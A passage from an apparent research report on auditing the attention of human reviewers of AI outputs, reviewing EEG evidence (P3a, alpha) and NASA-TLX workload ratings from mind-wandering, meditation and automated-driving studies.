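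Researchers at George Mason University had nine people drive a monotonous highway in a simulator for 20 minutes twice a day on five days. A tone sounded at intervals, and they pressed a button to say whether they had been thinking about driving or something else. They reported mind wandering 70% of the time, and in about a third of those cases they had not noticed it until the tone. The P3a to the tone was smaller when they had been mind wandering, but the N1 did not change reliably.

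The drivers also kept closer to the middle of the lane and made fewer steering corrections when their minds were wandering. Someone who judged them only by lane position might have thought they drove better when they were inattentive.

However, drivers in this experiment had to answer the tone, so it was not an irrelevant sound. The brain response to it may include some P3b, and the experiment had no frequent tones whose response could be subtracted. The result shows that inattentive drivers respond less to a sound they have to answer, but it is weaker evidence about barks that reviewers are supposed to ignore.

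Experiments with irrelevant sounds have often found changes in waves earlier than the P3a. Kam and Handy report that the N1 to an irrelevant tone was smaller just before people said their minds had been wandering from a visual task. In another experiment, people tried to focus on their breathing while tones played, and the mismatch negativity was weaker when their minds wandered. An auditor who measured only the P3a would miss both effects.

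An experiment with online lectures is closer to AI review, because people had to follow material on a screen and ignore background sounds. Conrad and Newman (2021), in *Measuring Mind Wandering During Online Lectures Assessed With EEG*, showed 48 students a 75-minute video about venture capital. A tone played about every 1.25 seconds, and one in five was higher-pitched. Ten times during the video, the students rated on a five-point scale how far their minds had wandered, and the researchers analysed the EEG responses to the tones from the 20 seconds before each rating.

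Conrad and Newman looked mainly at the P2, a positive wave that peaked at about 175 ms, and did not analyse the P3a. They expected the P2 to grow during mind wandering. Instead, the P2 to ordinary tones was smaller when students chose "somewhat mind wandering", and the P2 to rare tones was smaller when they chose the neutral middle option. There was no reliable change at "completely mind wandering", which students chose only 28 times out of 480. Conrad and Newman call the effects weak and possibly not reproducible. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that background tones can reveal whether someone is following material on a screen, although novel sounds and a P3a analysis might have worked better.

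The content of the thoughts may also matter. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2021), people supervised an automated drone as it avoided obstacles, pressed a button whenever they heard a beep, and reported about every two minutes what they had been thinking about. The analysis included 15 people. The N1 to the beeps was smaller when their thoughts had nothing to do with the task, and the P3 was larger when their minds had wandered to something related to the task than in the other states. People had to respond to the beeps, so this was not a pure P3a either. But a reviewer who is still thinking about the previous output may react differently from one who is thinking about dinner, even though neither is reading the output on the screen.

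### Meditation and the problem of focus

Cahn and Polich found a smaller P3a in people who were focusing closely on something undemanding. They tested 16 people experienced in Vipassana, a Buddhist practice of observing bodily sensations without reacting to them. The participants meditated in one session and let their minds wander through neutral thoughts and memories in the other. Half meditated first. The P3a to bursts of white noise averaged 3.3 microvolts during meditation and 5.4 microvolts during mind wandering.

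In this experiment, the P3a was smaller during meditation, the focused state, than during mind wandering. This doesn't contradict the driving result, because Cahn and Polich did not compare mind wandering with ordinary work. Both mind wandering and meditation could reduce the P3a relative to work, with meditation reducing it more. Deliberately letting the mind wander may also differ from drifting away from a task by accident.

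The result is a problem for the simplest capacity account. The meditators' P3a was smaller even though their task had no added targets or rules. They may have been using more capacity than it seems, or they may have learned not to react to interruptions. The difference at the frontal and central electrodes was clearest in those who practised longer each day, which fits the second explanation. But the experiment had no group of non-meditators, so it cannot show that the training caused the effect. If the training did cause it, a reviewer who meditates could have a smaller P3a than a colleague with the same workload.

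Seven of the 16 participants reported feeling drowsy while meditating, and meditation did not reduce the P3a in those seven. A reviewer's level of alertness could therefore hide an effect of concentration, and an auditor could not detect this from the P3a alone.

### One small P3a, two explanations

The formula at the start of this section assumed that reviewers leave all their spare capacity open to the outside world. The evidence on mind wandering suggests adding a term for this:

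P3a = k × u × (C − L),

where u is the share of spare capacity that is open to the surroundings. This is only a sketch, since nobody can measure u or L directly, but it shows how the confusion arises.

Suppose a reviewer has 10 units of capacity, and each unit open to the surroundings adds 1 microvolt to the P3a. In an absorbing review, the outputs take up 7 units and the reviewer leaves 90% of the rest open, so the P3a is 2.7 microvolts. In an easier review, the outputs take up 3 units and 90% of the rest is still open, so the P3a is 6.3 microvolts. If the reviewer drifts off, the outputs take up only 1 unit, but perhaps 30% of the other 9 is open to the surroundings, so the P3a is again 2.7 microvolts.

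| Reviewer's state | Spare capacity | Share open to surroundings | Predicted P3a | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in the review | Little | Most | Small | Harder tracking did not shrink it for Muller-Gass and colleagues |
| Attending with capacity to spare | Moderate or large | Most | Large | Focused meditators had a small one |
| Drifting | Large | Little | Small | Thoughts related to the task went with a larger P3 in the drone experiment |

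The amplitude alone therefore cannot distinguish an absorbed reviewer from a drifting one. A large P3a does not prove good reviewing either, because it measures a response to the probe sounds, and a reviewer can respond to those without looking at the outputs. A large response suggests that the reviewer is neither overloaded nor lost in thought, but someone who has stopped reading to listen to a conversation across the office would probably also react strongly to a bark.

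### Adding a second measurement

Auditors could try to resolve the ambiguity with a measurement that differs between absorbed and drifting reviewers.

An absorbed reviewer should show a large P3b to the outputs and a small P3a to the barks, while a drifting reviewer should show small responses to both. *Going AWOL in the brain* (2008) supports part of this. People pressed a button for each digit and held back when they saw an X. The P300 to the digits was smaller before they wrongly pressed for an X and before they reported mind wandering, so the result does not depend entirely on what people say about themselves.

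But a small P3b can also come from high workload. Fox, Ugolini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural evidence of visual-spatial influence on aural-verbal processes*, had people listen to spoken letters and decode some of them while monitoring moving dots. When the dots were easy to monitor, the P300 to the first letter was larger on trials where people answered correctly than on trials where they failed to answer. When the dots were hard to monitor, the researchers found no such difference, and the P300 on correct trials was smaller than with the easy dots. A reviewer who is also doing another demanding task could therefore have a smaller P3b to an output and still judge it correctly.

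Measuring the P3a during review is also difficult in practice. A digit appears at a known instant, and people can see hundreds in an hour. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each output, collecting 36 brain responses to new outputs takes more than three and a half hours. Smaller events, such as individual words or errors in the text, would provide more data but raise other problems.

**Alpha activity** is an EEG rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second. Over the back of the head, it was stronger during mind wandering in the driving simulator, the online lecture and the drone task (for thoughts unrelated to the task). It was a more consistent marker than any single ERP wave in these three experiments. Researchers can also measure it without probe sounds, and those in the driving experiment could measure it over the ten seconds before each tone instead of averaging over many minutes.

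When the P3a is small, weak alpha might then indicate absorption and strong alpha drifting. But Conrad and Newman cite other studies that found weaker alpha during mind wandering. In some of those studies, people meditated with their eyes closed and pressed a button when they noticed their minds had wandered, which may explain the difference, but one was of students in live lectures. Alpha can also increase when people hold information in memory, as a diligent reviewer often must. In the driving experiment, it also rose from day to day, so a fixed threshold would probably flag more and more people as drifting over time.

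An eye tracker can show that a reviewer never looked at the line with the error. This is useful evidence of a poor check, and neither the P3a nor alpha can provide it. But people can move their eyes across a page without taking it in, so looking at the right line does not prove that the reviewer read it.

The most direct option is to interrupt reviewers now and then and ask what they were just thinking about. *Going AWOL in the brain* offered three answers: "on-task", "tuned out" (aware that their mind was wandering) and "zoned out" (unaware of it). A question at the right moment can therefore catch a lapse that the person would not have reported unprompted.

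These questions interrupt both the work and the mind wandering, so an auditor cannot ask them very often, which limits how many brain responses can be labeled. In the lecture experiment, the 20 seconds before each question contained about 16 tones, of which about three were rare. If a novel sound played every 11 seconds, the same period would contain about two. At two per question, an auditor would need at least 18 reports of mind wandering to collect 36 responses from that state. If reviewers reported mind wandering as often as the students did, choosing one of the top two levels 23% of the time, this would take about 80 questions per person.

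Dishonest answers are a more serious obstacle. The students and drivers had little reason to hide a daydream, but a reviewer whose job is at stake has a strong one. Thought questions are therefore more useful in research with volunteers, where researchers could use them to test whether any combination of P3a, P3b, alpha and gaze separates absorbed reviewers from drifting ones. The study would also have to vary the difficulty of the review. If it compared only easy reviewing with mind wandering, even a measure that confuses drifting with hard work could appear to succeed.

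## How NASA-TLX turns a person's own ratings into a workload score

After finishing a task, people rate it themselves on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which takes a few minutes at most and requires no electrodes. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of achieving a particular level of performance. The performance level matters for auditing because a reviewer who settles for a lower standard also has a lower workload.

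Hart and Staveland wanted to replace single ratings of "overall workload", which varied a great deal between people doing the same task. One person's rating might reflect time pressure and another's might reflect effort, and nobody could tell which from the number. They analysed ratings of ten factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to flight simulation, and settled on six subscales. They dropped fatigue because, according to NASA's manual, it turned out to be irrelevant to workload, so reviewers have no subscale for reporting tiredness.

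### Six ratings and fifteen comparisons

After a task, the person marks a position on each of six lines. Each line runs from 0 to 100 in 20 intervals of 5 points. Five lines run from low to high. The sixth, performance, runs from good to poor, so a person who thinks they did well should give a low rating. Hart and Staveland warn that people can get this the wrong way round, especially when rating aloud.

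The person then sees the subscales in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. Six subscales make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. A subscale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights add up to 15.

Suppose a reviewer has just checked forty AI-written code changes before a deadline.

| Subscale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
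|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to reach that level of performance | 65 | 4 | 260 |
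| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 890 |

With rᵢ for the ratings and wᵢ for the weights, the weighted score is

weighted NASA-TLX = Σ wᵢrᵢ / 15 = 890 / 15 ≈ 59.

Many researchers leave out the comparisons and take a simple average, which they call the raw score:

raw NASA-TLX = Σ rᵢ / 6 = 270 / 6 = 45.

The two scores differ by 14 points, mainly because reviewing code involves almost no physical activity. Physical demand has a weight of 0, so its low rating doesn't affect the weighted score, but it counts for a sixth of the raw score and pulls it down. An employer who switched from the weighted score to the raw score would see a sharp drop even if the work stayed the same.

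Neither the weighted nor the raw score is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared them. Some found the raw score more sensitive to differences between tasks, some less sensitive and some no different, so Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a study of the questionnaire, found that the paired comparisons took up participants' time and frustrated them, but also added information about what workload meant to each person.

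### Telling easy work from hard work

NASA-TLX is quick to complete. In Hart and Staveland's experiments, people needed less than a minute for the six ratings and no more than two minutes for the comparisons, which they don't have to repeat for every batch of similar work. The ratings are also fairly stable. When the same people repeated the tasks four weeks later, their new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.83.

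NASA-TLX scores also separate easy tasks from hard ones. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of a simulated flight deck, on which people monitor gauges, track a target with a joystick, answer radio messages and manage fuel. The hard versions typically had about eight times as many events per minute as the easy ones. NASA-TLX scores averaged 25 for the easy versions and 63 for the hard ones.

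Purely mental tasks give similar results. Hardy (2021), in *Neuroergonomics*, describes an experiment in which 174 students solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Their workload scores rose with each added disc, from three to five. Among students solving the same puzzle, those who needed more moves and more time reported more workload. The ratings in the maze experiment by Frey and colleagues followed the same pattern.

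A manager could therefore use NASA-TLX to find out whether long programs strain reviewers more than short summaries do. A single score is much harder to interpret. In the flight-deck studies, average scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either. Hart thought researchers were a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high. People also rate a task partly by comparison with whatever they did just before it, so a moderately difficult batch of outputs may seem easy after a very difficult one.

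The rating format also affects the scores. In one of Hart and Staveland's experiments, ratings made on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings made on paper. Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* lists the lack of a standard scale design and inconsistent rounding among the criticisms of NASA-TLX. An auditor comparing a reviewer's scores over several months would have to keep the format, rounding and order of the work as constant as possible.

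### Demand is not attention

Suppose two reviewers each check twenty short summaries. One is an expert who reads them all properly and finds them easy, and the other clicks "approve" on each while thinking about a holiday. If both rate mental demand at 20, physical demand at 5, temporal demand at 15, performance at 10, effort at 15 and frustration at 10, they get the same raw score of 12.5, the average of the six ratings.

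An expert who finds the work easy and a reviewer who does very little of it can both honestly report a low workload. The performance scale does not separate them either, because someone who has not noticed any errors may sincerely believe there were none.

The effort scale comes closest to a question about attention, but people rate how hard they had to work to reach whatever level of performance they reached. Hart and Staveland note that people can keep their workload down by dropping parts of a task, lowering their standards or refusing to try harder. If scores fall after an employer doubles the number of outputs to review per hour, the reviewers may have become more skilled or stopped checking the difficult parts.

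High scores are ambiguous too. Hart points out that people can experience a very high workload in a monitoring task because it is boring. A reviewer who spends an hour trying to concentrate on repetitive outputs, and mostly fails, might truthfully report a lot of effort and frustration. An auditor who took that high score as evidence of careful reading would be wrong.

NASA-TLX is also limited by memory. People fill it in after the task or after a part of it, and Hart and Staveland observe that only the most recent experience is still directly accessible by then. A reviewer who drifted for ten minutes near the start of an hour may not remember it, and even one who does has to account for it in a single rating of the whole hour. Shorter batches would help, and a recording of the screen might too. NASA's manual cites two simulation experiments in which ratings that people gave while watching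 a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time. But a reviewer who was daydreaming during the task may read the output for the first time during the replay and rate how demanding that reading is.

Finally, the score depends on people rating their workload honestly. NASA-TLX has no check for dishonest ratings, and its questions make it obvious how to raise or lower the score. Reviewers have a reason to exaggerate their workload if they want more time per output, or if their employer treats high ratings as a sign of diligence.

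### Can six ratings be added up?

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to the combined score even when everyone answers honestly. They examined what arithmetic the ratings allow. Numbers on an *ordinal* scale show only which of two things is greater, while equal gaps on an *interval* scale represent equal differences. Bolton and colleagues concluded that analysts can usually treat each subscale as interval for a group of people but only as ordinal for an individual. They judged both ways of combining the subscales to be meaningless and recommended analysing the six separately.

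If the ratings are ordinal, which of two workloads has the higher average can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, a reviewer might rate one batch of outputs 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and a second batch 45 for both. The first batch averages 50 and the second 45, so the first seems to have been the heavier load. But on an ordinal scale, the 80 means only that mental demand was higher than in the second batch, and 65 would express this equally well. With 65 in place of 80, the first batch averages 42.5 and seems to have been the lighter load.

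Even if the subscales are treated as interval, ten points of frustration may not add as much to a person's workload as ten points of mental demand. The weights do not show how to convert points on one subscale to points on another, because they only count how often the person chose one subscale over another.

Hart and Staveland had already written that the ratings "may not have provided even interval data". They used the ratings anyway because the numbers changed reliably when they changed the tasks.

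*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) gives the most developed defence of this attitude, and predates the criticism by Bolton and colleagues. It distinguishes measurements that represent something real from measurements that are merely useful for prediction. On the second, "operational" view, a workload score is good enough if it predicts something important, such as errors, even if it doesn't correspond to any single quantity in a person's mind.

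Matthews and colleagues also present data that allow a rough test of this defence. They list ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, from studies with 101 to 342 participants. People with higher overall NASA-TLX scores did reliably worse on only four of the ten.

The individual subscales are more informative than the overall score. Three of the ten measures came from vigilance tasks, in which people watch for signals over a long period. People who reported more effort detected the signals better (correlations of 0.23 to 0.32), and people who rated their own performance as poor performed worse (−0.37 to −0.45). Because a high rating on the performance subscale means poor performance, someone who tries hard and succeeds gives a high effort rating and a low performance rating, which partly cancel in the overall score. In two of the three vigilance tasks, the overall score had no reliable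 relationship with performance.

This supports the advice to keep the subscales separate, at least for work that resembles monitoring. But correlations of 0.23 to 0.32 account for only about 5 to 10% of the differences in performance between people, which is far too little for the effort scale to identify an inattentive reviewer.

Many researchers still use the combined score. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* (Sáiz-Manzanares, Ortega-Renuncio and Marticorena-Sánchez, 2026) gives both formulas as standard ways to score the questionnaire. NASA calls the questionnaire "the gold standard" for measuring subjective workload on its website. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) examined whether fighter pilots training in simulators could rate fewer subscales without making the questionnaire less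 valid.

### Agreement with performance and physiology

If NASA-TLX and a physiological measure both tracked workload, they should rise and fall together, and an auditor could use one to check the other. The first mismatch researchers noticed was between ratings and performance. *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh, 1986) uses "dissociation" for cases in which people do better on one version of a task but feel that it is harder.

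Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, offer an explanation for why performance and workload ratings can diverge. Performance depends on how much mental capacity people devote to their tasks, how efficiently they use it, and whether two tasks compete for the same kind of capacity. How heavy the workload feels depends mainly on the total capacity devoted and on how much people have to hold in memory. If a bonus persuades reviewers to read every line, they may catch more errors and also report a higher workload. A manager who saw only the ratings might conclude that the bonus had made things worse.

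Physiological measures, which this theory does not cover, also often disagree with ratings. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios, looking for threats, changes or both. The researchers collected workload ratings and recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements, and blood flow and oxygen levels in the brain. Several of the measures responded to differences between the scenarios, and each was reliable on its own. Yet the ratings and the physiological measures were largely independent of one another, and the researchers found no general workload factor behind them. With 150 people, even a correlation of 0.3 between two measures would almost certainly have shown up.

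Two measures can both respond to difficulty without agreeing with each other. Suppose ten reviewers move from easy outputs to hard ones, and all ten give higher ratings and show a change in their EEG. Averaged over the group, both measures correctly indicate that the work got harder. But the reviewers whose ratings rose most may not be those whose EEG changed most, and if the two changes are unrelated, a reviewer's rating can't be used to predict that reviewer's EEG. The 2015 study therefore advises caution about combining measures for an individual operator, which is what an auditor would want to do.

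Questionnaires may not be much better at measuring workload in ordinary computer tasks. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire on a typical computer task in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* They found little evidence that either questionnaire was sensitive to the differences that matter to designers or agreed with other workload measures as it should. They also cite a review that counted 68 definitions of workload. If "workload" only means whatever a particular scale measures, we have no reason to expect two scales to agree.

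Self-ratings and physiological measures do sometimes agree. Hardy describes an experiment in which healthy older adults did a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Their average NASA-TLX scores rose from 20 to 28 to 51, and the scores correlated moderately with the P300. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock also suggest that ratings and physiology may agree better when researchers compare the same person at different times rather than different people. An audit could do this by following each reviewer from one batch to the next. However, the P300 and the P3a are not interchangeable, and the studies that recorded the P3a together with NASA-TLX mostly involved driving.

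There is still very little evidence from people working with AI. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had four people do complex tasks with a chatbot, with and without a tool that questioned them and then wrote the prompt. The average raw NASA-TLX score was 39.6 without the tool and 21.7 with it, and all four people reported less workload with the tool. The researchers also used EEG as an objective measure, dividing the strength of the theta rhythm (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) by that of the alpha rhythm. This ratio, which tends to rise with mental load, was lower with the tool in three people and higher in the fourth.

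Across the eight sessions, the ratio and the NASA-TLX score were essentially uncorrelated (−0.08), but the changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.82, so people with a larger drop in the EEG ratio tended to report a smaller drop in workload. With only four people, the usual 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −1.0 to +0.67, so the experiment is compatible with almost any relationship between the two measures, including fairly good agreement.

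Physical demand received the highest average rating of the five demand scales both with and without the tool, which is strange for people sitting at a computer. Its fall also contributed slightly more to the drop in the combined score than the fall in mental demand did. Unlike a single rating given at the end, the EEG could be split by activity. With the tool, the EEG ratio was 29% lower while people waited for the chatbot but only 7% lower while they checked its output against their criteria, which is the part of the session most like a reviewer's job.

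## P3a and NASA-TLX compared in people who drive and people who supervise automation

The most direct comparison of the P3a with NASA-TLX comes from two driving experiments by Figalová and colleagues that used the same sounds. The two measures seemed to agree when the researchers made driving harder in a simulator, but disagreed when a car did more of the driving on a test track. The test-track experiment is more relevant to auditing because participants had to watch an automatic system and correct its mistakes, as reviewers do.

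### Remembering speed signs in a simulator

In the simulator, 23 drivers followed speed signs along a rural road. A new sign appeared every 20 seconds and stayed visible for 3 seconds. On the easy drive, people kept to the speed on the current sign. On the hard drive, they kept to the speed from two signs earlier and had to remember the two newer signs. If the last three signs read 70, 90 and 60, a driver should have been driving at 70 while remembering 90 and 60. Each drive had 52 signs.

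The road and the controls were the same on both drives, so the main difference was how much people had to remember. A reviewer who checks code against a list of requirements has a similar memory load but doesn't have to steer at the same time.

The average raw NASA-TLX score rose from 42.5 on the easy drive to 58.5 on the hard one. Mental demand rose most, from 37 to 78. Effort, frustration and time pressure also rose, while physical demand and self-rated performance did not change reliably.

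Figalová and colleagues report that the P3a was smaller on the difficult drive, as the capacity account predicts. However, the averages in the paper increase from 1.429 microvolts on the easy drive to 2.471 on the difficult one. This is probably a copying error, because the paper gives 2.471 as both the average and the standard deviation for the difficult drive, and its abstract, results and discussion all describe a decrease.

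The statistics also suggest that the P3a decreased. The paper reports t = 1.937 for 23 people and p = .033, which matches a one-sided test, meaning a test for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give p = .066. If the researchers had tested for a decrease and the P3a had increased, p would have been about .967. The sign of t doesn't show which way the P3a changed, because the paper also reports a positive t for NASA-TLX, which increased. A May 2024 copy of the paper has the same averages and no correction.

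Figalová and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect, so a one-sided test is defensible. But they do not state that their test was one-sided, and the result would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The result is best treated as weak evidence of a decrease whose size in microvolts is unknown.

Even if the decrease is real, the P3a distinguished the drives much less clearly than NASA-TLX did. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes gives 1.53 for NASA-TLX and 0.40 for the P3a. If the changes follow a normal curve, about 94% of drivers gave the hard drive a higher workload rating, but only about 66% had a smaller P3a during it. For the other third, the hard drive would have looked easier judging by the P3a. Recording noise would explain some of these reversals, but an auditor's recordings would be noisy too.

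The paper also doesn't report whether the drivers whose ratings rose most had the largest drop in P3a, so it cannot show that one measure can replace the other.

### Sitting still, being driven and driving

Before these experiments, simulator studies had mostly found that the P3a was largest when people had nothing to do, smaller when the car drove itself, and smallest when they drove it themselves.

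In *Event-related potentials and secondary task performance during simulated driving*, Wester, Böcker and colleagues (2008) had 20 people keep a simulated car in its lane and do an oddball task, separately and together. The P3a to novel sounds was much smaller during driving than when the car was stationary. Wester later found a similar reduction in people driving on real roads.

Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, added an automated drive. Eighteen students sat with their hands on a steering wheel and looked at a still picture of the road, drove along it, or watched a recording of someone else's drive, presented as an automated car. The P3a averaged 10.3 microvolts for the still picture, 7.8 for the automated drive and 6.2 for manual driving. The difference between automated and manual driving was only just statistically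 significant (p = .048). These voltages can't be compared with those of Figalová and colleagues, who used a different electrode reference.

The students could not influence the recorded drive and had no faults to correct, so they were closer to passengers than to supervisors. Van der Heiden and colleagues also collected NASA-TLX ratings but did not publish them, so it is unknown whether the ratings followed the same order as the P3a.

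Half of the students had to press a button when they heard a slightly higher tone, and the other half ignored all the sounds. Neither group had to respond to the novel sounds, but the P3a to them averaged 9.6 microvolts in the group that listened for the tone and 6.6 in the other group. This difference of 3 microvolts is almost twice the difference between automated and manual driving. This is another reason to keep reviewers from listening for the barks.

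*Steering Demands Diminish the Early-P3, Late-P3 and RON Components* (Scheer, Bülthoff and Chuang, 2016) had a better comparison condition. Its 24 participants used a joystick to keep a rotating line level, and at other times watched a replay of the same display. The P3a to environmental sounds was smaller when people steered than when they watched. The response to rare beeps did not change reliably, which is another reason to use environmental sounds such as barks and laughter as probes.

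Scheer and colleagues also made the steering easier or harder by changing how abruptly the line moved or how it responded to the joystick. People rated the hard versions as more demanding on NASA-TLX. The researchers then compared each person's P3a during steering with that person's P3a in the replay condition. More people had a reliably smaller P3a during hard steering than during easy steering. But some had no reliable reduction with hard steering, and a few had one only with easy steering. Scheer and colleagues suggest that people differ in how well they steer and in how much the sounds mean to them. Reviewers would differ in the same ways, so a group result would not guarantee that the test works for a particular reviewer.

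### Is it the thinking or the responding?

In most of these comparisons, people with a smaller P3a had to do more with their hands as well as think harder. Two experiments with spoken words tried to vary only how hard people had to think.

In *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility during automated driving* (van der Heiden, Kenemans and colleagues, 2021), 24 people rode in a simulated automated car and heard nouns. They either repeated each noun or said a verb for the object's use, such as "hit" for "hammer". A probe sound followed each noun. The P3a was smaller with the word task than without it, but finding a verb reduced it no more than repeating the noun did.

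Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024), in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, added a condition in which people only listened to the noun. One group of 16 either listened to the noun or repeated it, and another group of 16 either listened to it or found a verb. The probe sounds came either just as the noun ended or 200 ms later. The P3a was smaller when people had to repeat the noun or find a verb than when they heard no noun, but it was not smaller when they only listened. They concluded that having to respond aloud affects the P3a and that cognitive load does not.

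This conflicts with Harmony's word-making experiment, in which people spoke in both conditions and the P3a was still smaller when they had to think. The timing of the probe sounds could explain the disagreement, because people may have barely started to look for a verb 200 ms after the end of a noun. The 2024 experiment also used separate groups of 16 people for repeating and for finding a verb, so it could detect only a large difference between the two tasks.

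If Janssen and colleagues are right, the P3a has a serious weakness as a test of reviewers. Someone who silently reads an AI output is more like the participants who listened than those who spoke, so careful reading might leave the P3a unchanged, while typing a correction might reduce it. An experiment on reviewers should therefore compare careful and careless reading when nobody is typing, clicking or speaking.

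### An easier drive and a smaller brain response

Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, found almost the reverse of the usual pattern. Twenty people made six drives of about five minutes in a simulator, three by hand and three in a car that steered and controlled its own speed. They knew the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to monitor it. On every drive, they pressed a button when they heard a rare high tone.

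People rated the automated drives as less demanding on the mental demand subscale of NASA-TLX, the only subscale used. The P3 shrank during these drives, although it should have grown if less demanding work simply freed capacity for the tones. This P3 was mainly a P3b, because people had to respond to the tones and the researchers measured the brain response over the middle and back of the head. It is therefore only indirect evidence about the P3a.

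The ratings also changed when the P3 did not, and vice versa. People rated driving at 120 km/h as more demanding than driving at 70 km/h, but the P3 did not differ between the two speeds. Over the six drives, the P3 shrank and people reported feeling sleepier, but their ratings of mental demand did not change reliably. A questionnaire about demand could therefore miss a reviewer's tiredness late in the afternoon, and the P3 could miss an increase in the pace of work.

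Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that automation caused *underload*, meaning that the task demanded so little that people gave less attention to everything, including the tones. They discuss Young and Stanton's theory that a person's capacity temporarily shrinks when a task is easy. In the formula from the section on what a smaller P3a says about attention, C would then fall along with L, and an easier task could leave less capacity free. Alternatively, capacity may stay the same while people invest less effort. Although the P3 was smaller, people still responded correctly to more than 98% of the tones and were no slower.

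### Supervising a real car

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system and intervene at once if something goes wrong. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself, so the driver can do other things but must take over when the car signals. A reviewer who must check every output has roughly a Level 2 role, and one who steps in only when an AI agent signals for help has roughly a Level 3 role.

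Figalová and colleagues compared manual driving with Level 2 and Level 3 automation on a former military airfield in Germany. Thirty people aged 22 to 64, none of whom had used an automated car before, travelled in loops of about two kilometres at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves, with a safety driver beside them. They supervised the car constantly in the Level 2 condition, and could relax in the Level 3 condition unless the car signalled them to take over, which it never did. They filled in NASA-TLX after each condition.

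The car followed the same route at the same speed in both automated conditions, which differed only in the instructions and a planned fault. About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, the safety driver made the car drift slowly to the right on a straight stretch. Nothing was in the car's way, but the person in the driver's seat was supposed to notice and steer back. If they did not, the safety driver corrected the course without explanation.

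Figalová and colleagues correctly predicted that supervising at Level 2 would feel as demanding as manual driving and that Level 3 would feel easier. They also predicted that the P3a would be about the same at Level 2 as in manual driving and larger at Level 3, where people should have had more spare capacity, but neither of these predictions held.

| Measure | Manual driving | Level 2, supervising constantly | Level 3, free to relax |
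|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, average of six subscales | 5.4 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Effort | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| P3a in microvolts | 1.436 | 1.046 | 0.920 |

The ratings appear to be in steps on a 20-step scale rather than points out of 100. The overall averages in the table come from the six subscale averages in the paper. Manual driving averages 2.4 steps above Level 3 in the table, but the paper prints a difference of 3.5. The effect size in the paper fits 2.4, so the 3.5 is probably another misprint, and it does not change the conclusion.

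The NASA-TLX score hardly changed between manual driving and Level 2, but the P3a was 27% smaller at Level 2 (p = .045). From Level 2 to Level 3, the score fell by about half, while the P3a differed by only 0.13 microvolts. Figalová and colleagues did not test that P3a difference, but it was probably too small for this experiment to detect, since the standard errors for their comparisons with manual driving were about 0.21 microvolts.

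NASA-TLX ratings and the P3a were both lower at Level 3 than in manual driving, with the P3a 36% smaller (p = .011). This is the clearest conflict with the capacity account, because if lower ratings meant more spare capacity, the P3a should have been larger.

The comparison between Level 2 and Level 3 is the most relevant to auditing. The same people sat in the same car on the same route, once told to supervise the automation and once allowed to relax. An auditor would want a test of attention to separate those two situations clearly, which the NASA-TLX did but the P3a did not.

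The questionnaire's success is less impressive than it looks, however. People filled it in after driving, and the Level 2 drive had gone wrong while the Level 3 drive had gone smoothly. The fault may have made them report more frustration and rate their own performance as worse after the Level 2 drive. They had also heard beforehand which condition required constant attention, so they may have rated what the task was supposed to demand.

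NASA-TLX ratings do not rank the levels of automation consistently either. Figalová and colleagues cite a study in British traffic in which people rated Level 2 as more demanding than manual driving, though it had only eight participants, all from the project team. They also cite a study on a German motorway that found no difference between manual driving and Level 3. The disagreement on the test track therefore does not show that the questionnaire was right and the P3a wrong.

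### Why the P3a fell

*Competition for capacity* could explain part of the result. Figalová and colleagues cite a suggestion that drivers underestimate the load of passive supervision. If people at Level 2 carried a heavy load without noticing it, their P3a would shrink but their workload ratings would not rise. But people at Level 3 had even less to do, and their P3a was no larger. Competition could explain that too only if something other than driving occupied them.

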